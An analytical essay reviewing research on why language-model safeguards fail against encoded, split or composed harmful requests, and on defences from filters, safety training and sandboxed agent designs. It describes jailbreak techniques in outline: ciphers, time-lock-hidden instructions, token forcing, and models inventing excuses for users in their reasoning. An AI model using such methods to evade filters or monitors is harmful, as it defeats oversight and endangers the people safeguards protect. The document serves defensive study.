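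But this doesn't stop the one attacker whose request succeeds three times in four. In the remaining cases, the random re-coding leaves D unchanged and the filter blocks it. The theorem shows that a filter with access only to the output can't guarantee that it will block everything forbidden, but it doesn't show that a lot will get through or that blocking some outputs is pointless.

A user who chooses the re-coding after receiving A, so that A decodes to D, must already know D, and so learns nothing from the model. To learn something new, the user has to choose the re-coding first and get the model to apply it, which normally means describing it in the prompt. A filter that reads the prompt and the answer together can then undo the re-coding, or block the request if it can't.

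Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't apply to a filter that checks both the input and the output. But they argue that such a filter still has to judge complicated inputs, and that a user can split a request across separate conversations, a technique they call mosaic prompts. The first argument relies on Rice's theorem and has the same limits.

The premise about the model's abilities has held up better. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models made arithmetic mistakes and might fail to apply a complicated re-coding, but expected tools for running code to solve this. Current models routinely use such tools. But attackers usually don't know exactly which strings a filter permits, so they can't choose a re-coding that turns a particular forbidden answer into a particular innocent one. They have to use a general-purpose cipher, and a filter can block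 text that looks enciphered.

In the 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a filter to be able to verify every case may be "overly conservative". One of their remedies is to let the model output only strings that the developer has approved in advance. This would provide a guarantee, but its strictest form would turn the model into a large lookup table.

### Hiding a request behind a computation

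Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a filter can miss hidden content even when the user and the model share no secret code. Anyone who does enough computing can uncover the content. The filter fails only because it has to work much faster than the model it protects.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a long, predictable time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. In the original design, the solver squares a number *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this with each new remainder, for *t* squarings in total. The number *n* is the product of two primes that only the puzzle's creator knows.

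If *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they subtract one from each prime and multiply the results to get 60. Dividing 2¹⁰ by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so they can compute 2⁴ and get the same answer, 16, with only two squarings. The results soon repeat with numbers this small, but a real puzzle uses an enormous *n* and as many squarings as the creator wants.

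Ball and colleagues assume that solvers have no shortcut of their own. Cryptographers have assumed this for decades, but nobody has proved it. A quantum computer could break this version of the puzzle, but newer versions are based on a different problem that may resist quantum computers.

The next step is to hide the puzzle. There are many ways to word an innocent request for a poem, and a program that imitates honest users would choose among them at random. Ball and colleagues show that a puzzle disguised as random digits can determine these choices instead. The resulting prompt reads like an ordinary request, but a recipient who knows how the program works can reconstruct its choices and recover the puzzle.

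They then describe a model that checks every prompt for a puzzle. If it finds one, it solves it and follows the instruction locked inside. Otherwise, it behaves normally. A filter much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it must block innocent prompts at almost the same rate as those containing puzzles.

In the theorem, a filter is "much faster" than a model that takes about *t* steps if the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a filter for a million-step model would have to take fewer than about a thousand steps. Ball and colleagues point out that commercial filters are much smaller than the models they guard, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth as long as its model. The squaring puzzle would probably defeat that filter too.

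### A model built to be fooled

The main reason to be cautious about this result is that it relies on a specially built model. As Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, the theorem shows that someone could build a malicious version of an honest model that filters can't protect. It doesn't establish that any model now in use is open to attack. An ordinary model doesn't look for hidden puzzles in requests for poems. *Quanta Magazine*'s *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the theorem less carefully, as meaning that there will always be a way past any filter, for any future technology.

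Ball and colleagues have a reasonable reply. An outside body such as a regulator may have to filter models whose inner workings it can't inspect. Its filter should then work for every model, and one counterexample shows that it won't. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights, as Ball and colleagues recommend. The argument is much weaker for a company that filters a model it trained itself, unless that training has gone badly wrong.

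Their 2025 preprint, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, adds that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. A flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network once seemed artificial, but in 2016 someone exploited it to steal over 60 million dollars.

*Quanta Magazine* reports a similar but simpler attack, in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues drew on the time-lock idea to hide requests in a puzzle that the models could solve but their filters could not. It worked on several commercial chatbots in 2025, none of them built to cooperate, and Fairoze said that it used no actual cryptography. The difference in computing power between filter and model is therefore a practical weakness. But a somewhat stronger filter can solve a simple puzzle, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this attack.

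A filter could also rewrite prompts before passing them on, which might destroy anything hidden in them. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting fails too if the filter makes only the kinds of edit that a watermark can survive. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that shows which model wrote a text.) No known watermark survives every edit, so the proof doesn't rule out a filter that rewrites prompts heavily while keeping their meaning.

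### Output filters and judgement

For output filters, Ball and colleagues allow the filter to be more powerful than the model. They define harm by a separate measure, which represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. They then construct a model that locks harmful content inside innocent-looking answers, and a measure that unlocks the content and rates its harm. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from ordinary ones.

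In this construction, unlocking an answer takes exponentially longer than writing it, so a person trying to extract a forbidden recipe couldn't unlock it either. The formal result is therefore a better model of harm that emerges slowly than of this kind of misuse. Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. With an easier puzzle, the argument would apply to misuse, but only if the user were willing to use more computing power on an answer than the filter did.

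*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper that restates the result as a security game, notes that the measure of harm depends only on the answer, while the filter also receives the prompt. The measure therefore ignores who asked and why. This is a considerable simplification, because the same chemistry answer may be harmless when a student asks for it and dangerous when someone else does.

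Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". One proposal they criticise, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is to use "Scientist AIs", which explain the world but pursue no goals, to vet the actions of more powerful AI agents. Ball and colleagues object that an agent can fool a weaker guard, while an equally capable guard would make the agent unnecessary.

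The second half of this objection is hasty, because judging whether a plan is acceptable is a different task from devising one. A capable guard can be worth using even if it could have done the original work, since an attacker would then have to fool two systems instead of one. Marinov and Fitzgerald confirm that the theorem doesn't rule out an input filter as strong as the model. They add that inputs designed to deceive such a filter might still succeed, and that its developers would have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy.

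The final version of the paper moves the discussion of judgement to an appendix and ends by claiming that investment in safety must match or exceed investment in capability. The theorems don't establish this either. They show that much weaker filters can fail, but not how much a developer should spend or that equal spending would be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November 2026 paper, cites Ball and colleagues on fundamental limits to monitoring. The citation is fair if it refers to monitoring from outside by a much weaker system. The theorems don't cover monitors that read a model's internal activity, or a model that judges requests for itself.

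### Behaviours made rare but not removed

Safety training is meant to produce a model that judges for itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that such training can't guarantee safe behaviour as long as it makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it.

They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

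P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source, P₋, before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt can raise the weight again. The model continues a text in the style of whichever source was more likely to have produced it, so text typical of the bad source makes a bad continuation more likely. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are.

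Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1. They prove that some prompt will bring the model's expected score to within ε of the bad source's level, or below it, and that this prompt needs no more than

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Since α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. In their experiments, plausible values were 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With values of 20 and 5, the bad source has a weight of about two in a billion. Taking ε as 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about five sentences. Making the behaviour another thousand times rarer adds fewer than one and a half sentences.

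The same framework covers some common precautions. A developer who has the model write several answers and picks the best-behaved one forces the attacker to use a longer prompt, but the extra length again grows only logarithmically with the number of answers. Fixed instructions at the start of a conversation help more, since the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to their length. The model's own refusals also make the attack harder, because they are text typical of the good source.

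Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. They trained a copy to behave badly on traits such as agreeableness, then gave the original model prompts written by the copy. The original's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, close to the three or so that the theory predicted, and a standard set of good-behaviour instructions delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times as large for this model as for the version without RLHF. They conjecture that RLHF generally makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

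Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a lower limit on the rate of harmful outputs in newer models. They assume that training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without making any output impossible, and they add filters with limited computing power. The rate fell as the filters made more attempts to find a safe answer, but it levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter.

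This is weak evidence of a permanent floor. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful outputs by keywords, so a refusal that mentioned the forbidden subject might count as harmful. Several of their filters also relied on keywords or similar simple scores, so the results may not carry over to the trained classifiers that AI companies use. A rate that stops falling with one kind of filter may also fall further with a better one.

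A more basic doubt concerns the mixture that Wolf and colleagues assume. Any model's outputs can be split into a better part and a worse part, but their theorem needs a bad part that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinct from the good part however long the text becomes. They could not extract such a part from Llama 2, so they trained a copy of the model to stand in for the bad part. They also score single sentences, so their result concerns whether the next sentence shows a bad trait, and it doesn't show that the model will produce a long and accurate set of forbidden instructions.

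The theorem also treats the user's words as evidence about which source is producing the text. This is reasonable for a base model, but a chat model can learn from training that the user and the assistant are different speakers, and that the assistant replies politely even to a page of abuse. Abusive prompts would then be about as likely under the good source as under the bad one, so they would do little to change the odds between the two. The theorem would no longer guarantee that a short successful prompt exists.

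## The view that better training can close the gaps

The second view is that composed requests succeed because of gaps in safety training, which better training can close. If a model can work out what request a set of pieces forms, it should also be able to learn to refuse that request. The theorem from Wolf and colleagues doesn't rule this out.

### Two ways that safety training fails

Much of the work on this view starts from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a user might add harmless-looking instructions about style that make a refusal hard to write. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to follow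 them, and once it has begun to comply it usually continues.

The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities that safety training does not address. For example, a model may be able to read a simple code but have learned to refuse only from examples in plain language, so it may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in ordinary words.

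Composed prompts fit this description well. A model's pre-training data contains a huge amount of computer code, from which it learns to assign names and join text. The examples used to teach refusal presumably contained few requests that use these operations.

Wei and colleagues tested their diagnosis on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and 317 that GPT-4 generated. Attacks based on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers, so the attack evidently depended on the content of the instructions and not just on the extra text.

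GPT-3.5 Turbo withstood some of the more complicated attacks, including an automated method of splitting up requests, because it couldn't follow them, while GPT-4 could and was therefore vulnerable. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests.

### Safeguards as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not be enough to close the gaps. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simpler filter can't flag a request written in a code that only the model can decode.

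Parity is a sensible goal for composition in particular, because a model needs some ability to assemble the pieces of a request and could use the same ability to check what they mean together. The difficulty is getting the model to do this.

Wei and colleagues were not confident that existing methods could close the gaps. In the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the model loses reward for moving too far from the base model, so safety competes with what the model learned in pre-training. They suggested that developers might have to build human values into pre-training.

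The diagnosis also predicts that a model whose safety training covered two attack techniques only separately may resist each one but fail when an attacker combines them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this prediction with compound attacks and presents the results as confirming it.

### Reasoning about a written policy

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a training method that comes close to parity. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that earlier models had to infer the rules from labelled examples and respond immediately. The new method teaches a model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering.

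OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has not yet had safety training. Such a model writes a chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before its answer. The developers give the model a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, and record its reasoning and answer. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Next, they train it with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that has access to the policy.

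In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help with evading the police and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model, o1, decodes the request in its chain of thought, concludes that the user is trying to get around the policy, and refuses. Here the constraint applies to the composed request because the model reconstructs it before deciding how to respond. ChatGPT wrote out the request in its answer in 2023, but o1 doesn't need to.

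According to OpenAI, o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was more willing to answer harmless requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, welcomed the results but pointed out that people had designed those jailbreaks for models that don't reason about a policy. Attacks aimed at the reasoning might work better.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much better o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks when they reason for longer, without any training against those attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem while an attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For a given amount of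 effort by the attacker, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Most tests with malicious instructions on web pages gave similar results.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were about the same. Of the successful attacks reused from other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

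Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues let an automated attacker freely reword harmful requests, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing any sign of bad intent and asking for general information. The researchers think that many of the resulting answers didn't break OpenAI's policy at all, although the grading program counted them as harmful. If so, the model applied the rules correctly, and no amount of reasoning would have made it refuse. This leaves the problem of composition, because someone can use an answer the policy allows as part of something it forbids.

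Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data; rules exist; it knows the rules; and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with the last condition.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning makes a model more robust if the components of an attack resemble its training data, because the model can then combine what it has already learned. Models that are already fairly robust therefore gain the most. This is encouraging for the view that training can deal with composition, since developers may not have to train on every combination, but they do have to train on the components. Even a little training on attacked examples makes the extra reasoning more useful.

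Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning. The effect reverses if an attacker can read the chain of thought, presumably because a longer chain gives forbidden material more chances to appear. In OpenAI's example, o1's reasoning contains the decoded request, which is harmless only because the user already knows it.

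### When reasoning leads away from refusal

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière doubts that any of this training goes deep enough. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and attackers exploit conflicts between these norms. People face similar manipulation, but they can stop and think about which norm matters more in the circumstances. Millière argues that existing methods give models only shallow dispositions to respond safely to particular prompts, with no general ability to resolve such conflicts. Millière also argues that reasoning models haven't solved the problem and may have new weaknesses.

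Deliberative alignment is meant to provide the kind of deliberation that Millière finds missing. Whether o1 engages in genuine normative reasoning is debatable, but for preventing misuse it matters more whether its refusals extend to unfamiliar prompts. The results from Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the refusals do extend to some degree, at least when the rules are clear.

But reasoning can also undermine safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming, but not about safety. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained tricks. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of these failures, the model made up an excuse for the user in its chain of thought, for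 example that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an invented excuse, the chain of thought also described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models whether each request was safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests correctly.

This is good evidence for Millière's claim that refusal can be a shallow disposition. For one family of models, a thousand examples of puzzles and scientific problems were enough to undo it. But Yong and Bach also found that adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data produced a model that refused over 95% of harmful requests and still reasoned well. That looks like a gap in coverage that developers can easily fill for plainly worded requests, though composed requests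 might need many more examples.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tries to make reasoning models safer by tracing their unsafe behaviour to the base model, which is roughly the source Wei and colleagues would have expected.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A rule that depends on the apparent intent of a request is easy to avoid by rewording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused to provide the same information when the question sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore switched to training based on the safety of the answer, a method it calls safe completion.

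During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a score *s* for how well it follows the safety policy and a score *h* for how helpful it is, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Suppose that a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. However, an answer that broke the policy slightly could still earn more under this formula. If it scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.7.

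Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because the two models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion made answers safer when intent was unclear but made little difference otherwise, so GPT-5's improvement on malicious prompts may have another cause.

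GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Judging the answer is a better way to deal with composition than judging the request, because it shouldn't matter whether a user assembled a harmful answer from harmless-looking pieces. But the model scores each answer separately, so the method doesn't by itself stop a user from later combining several acceptable answers into something harmful. The prompts also came from ordinary use, which is a much easier test than prompts from a determined attacker.

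Some later work still distinguishes between requests to accept and requests to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives.

### Refusing after the first few words

An answer can also go wrong after it has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a response in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the base model, which had no safety training, start with a refusal phrase reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

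Training could produce this result by making only the first token of a harmful answer less likely. The probability of the whole answer equals the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If the first token is very unlikely, so is the whole answer, even if training hasn't changed the probability of the rest. Training examples rarely correct this, because people don't normally write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. An attacker who gets the model past its opening words therefore meets little further resistance.

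Qi and colleagues wrote 256 such examples, each pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer that turned into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on these examples along with ordinary prompts, and compared how often attacks succeeded before and after.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forcing the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
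| Adding a computer-optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for choosing tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model was nearly as useful as before on ordinary tasks. Although the training used only broken-off answers, it also helped against the last two attacks, which supports the idea that several attacks can exploit the same weakness. The optimised strings still worked almost one time in five.

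Later methods strengthen refusal further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at that point clearly distinguishes harmful from harmless content, and the distinction becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. Models that continue with a harmful answer may therefore still have the information they need to stop.

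Such training can help with a composed request whose meaning becomes clear only as the model carries it out. The constraint then applies to the answer as it is being written, although the model can't react until the text contains some sign of harm.

### Interrupting the model's internal processing

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, go further by changing a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method trains the representations that accompany harmful output to differ from the originals, pushing the cosine of the angle between old and new towards zero, which would make them perpendicular. It also keeps the representations of harmless text as close as possible to the originals. When the modified model starts to produce something harmful, its processing should break down, whatever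 the prompt.

Zou and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, averaged over ten tests, nine of which involved attacks. The average fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%, but the Llama model refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

The method needs examples of harmful output, though not of attacks. How well it protected against a category of harm depended largely on how similar that category was to those in the training data. Coverage therefore remains a problem, though collecting the main kinds of harmful output is probably easier than collecting all the prompts that might produce them. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and receives one answer. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the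 Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the models every time by directly altering the numbers that represent the input, which a user who can only type text can't do.

A composed request has no special advantage against a circuit breaker, because the breaker acts on the harmful output as it forms. But if a user splits a task into answers that are each harmless, there may be no harmful representation to interrupt.

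### One patch at a time

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues from the history of computer security that attackers will keep winning against safety fine-tuning. Developers patch the attacks they know about but leave similar ones open. New attacks also take much less effort to create than new defences. Because safety training comes only after pre-training, a model can act on many more inputs than fine-tuning can cover.

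Williams-King and colleagues compare jailbreaks with memory errors, which still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities after decades of research on defences. Languages such as Rust avoid these errors by design, and the researchers want AI developers to look for similarly principled solutions, including formal guarantees where a failure would be catastrophic.

The record of Claude v1.3 fits their account, since Anthropic seems to have closed off role-play while leaving other attacks open. One of their main examples is that, for 22 months, a single short phrase could override the instructions developers place at the start of a conversation with OpenAI's models. But those instructions are part of the prompt, so this is weak evidence about behaviour trained into the model. The comparison with Rust is also hard to apply. Rust can rule out memory errors because they have an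 exact definition, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer.

The best reply is that a repair doesn't have to address only one attack. The broken-off answers from Qi and colleagues and the circuit breakers each reduced the success of several attacks that weren't in the training data. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out how much difference this can make. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, and in each round a developer comes across one at random and repairs it. The expected number of rounds needed to repair them all is

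N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 1,000 attacks, this is about 7,485 rounds, because towards the end the developer mostly finds attacks they have already fixed. If the attacks fall into ten families of equal size, and each repair covers a whole family, the same formula with *N* = 10 gives about 29 rounds. Even if only half the repairs worked, the developer would need about 59 rounds, provided failed repairs didn't undo earlier ones.

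This supports the more modest aim in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) of making a system as hard to break as possible. The paper describes guaranteeing safety through technical advances alone as unrealistic, and recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models.

The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. Even a large family of attacks can keep working for a long time if developers rarely come across it. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attacks, but a more capable model can be vulnerable to new ones. For example, GPT-4 could be attacked with encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand.

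## The view that guarantees must come from outside the model

The third view is that anyone can program a language model by writing to it, and that nobody can guarantee how it will behave. Safety then has to come from safeguards outside the model, or from limits on what the model learns. David C's advice to rely on ordinary, predictable software fits this view. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a description of one such design that treats models as "fundamentally untrusted components within a secure software framework".

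Developers have applied this view by filtering a model's inputs and outputs, removing dangerous material from the training data, and using software to limit what an output can trigger, which is the only one of the three methods with anything close to a proof.

### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemistry, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then add versions of these examples that are translated, reworded or disguised with known jailbreak techniques, singly and in combination. One classifier judges prompts.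 Another reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model provides. In the most successful reports, participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that scored points through length.

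Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project usually has many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six questions in ten. At that rate, someone who needed ten detailed answers would get all of them about 0.6% of the time, if success at each step were independent of the others. That assumption is generous to the defender, but composition here works against the attacker, who can't use the result if a part is missing.

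The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. To test it, Sharma and colleagues combined what they call "jailbreak primitives" into thousands of automated attacks, using techniques kept out of the filters' training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. A filter can therefore learn to catch combinations that were not in its training data. But the people in the bounty programme spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never tested the improved version, which had the low refusal rate.

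Sharma and colleagues also compared filters with safety training on a sample of prompts from the programme. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the same model with it. An input filter brought this down to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%. The difference is striking, even though the comparison is a little unfair to safety training, because many of these attackers had already reworded their questions to look innocent, and the model predates most of the training methods OpenAI and others have since developed.

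### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's later testing found attacks that got past both filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues sort them into two kinds in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text and has the model reassemble it, much as Kang and colleagues did in 2023. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model phrase its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

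Filters that check the prompt and the answer separately can miss a forbidden topic discussed in code words. As a harmless example, suppose a company forbids threads on inflation. A user proposes that "rain" will mean inflation and "umbrellas" will mean interest rates, then asks for a thread on rain. The input filter receives what looks like an odd but innocent word game, and the output filter receives what looks like advice about umbrellas. A filter that has both the prompt and the answer can substitute the original words back. The re-coding theorem from Glukhov and colleagues does not rule out this remedy.

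Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. The classifier also helps with requests split into scattered pieces, because when the model starts to answer, it often reassembles the pieces in a way that looks like a cipher. The researchers then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps and had people attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

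| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost compared with the first system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

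The final version needs so little extra compute because its first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes as it writes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system then combined the two results to decide whether to flag the exchange. It flagged one exchange in 2,000. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of wrong refusals must be lower. Because the probe uses the model's internal activity, this safeguard is only partly outside the model, and the proofs about weak filters don't cover it.

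The evidence on robustness is thinner than the evidence on cost. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, and their 14 jailbreaks were split between them at random in proportion to the number of queries, there would be about a 15% chance of the last system having one or none. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. But expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

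These tricks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. When they wrapped the questions in two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Because one attack lowered the score so much less than the other, they worry that somebody can probably find a disguise that lowers it even less.

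The classifiers are a considerable practical success, but they don't provide a guarantee. They are trained models, and Anthropic knows only how often they fail under a certain amount of attack, which is also all OpenAI knows about the trained refusals of its own models. The classifiers cover a few dangerous subjects, and a filter that checks one exchange at a time won't catch a user who combines harmless answers from several exchanges.

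### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, aims at a guarantee against prompt injection in AI agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to send messages or make payments. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years and called the design an exception.

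In the design TechSpot describes, a "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, but never reads emails or documents. A separate "quarantined" model reads those, and it has no tools or memory. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the plumber's last email, has the quarantined model find the amount and account number in it, and makes the payment. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the files won't be deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one. If the email gives a false account number, the quarantined model will pass it on. But the interpreter has recorded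 that the number came from an email, so a policy can block the payment or require the user to confirm it.

The two protections match the two kinds of attack on ordinary software, those that divert a program's jumps and those that corrupt its data without changing the jumps. CaMeL's fixed program deals with diversion. Corrupted data is harder to deal with, and protection against it depends entirely on the policies.

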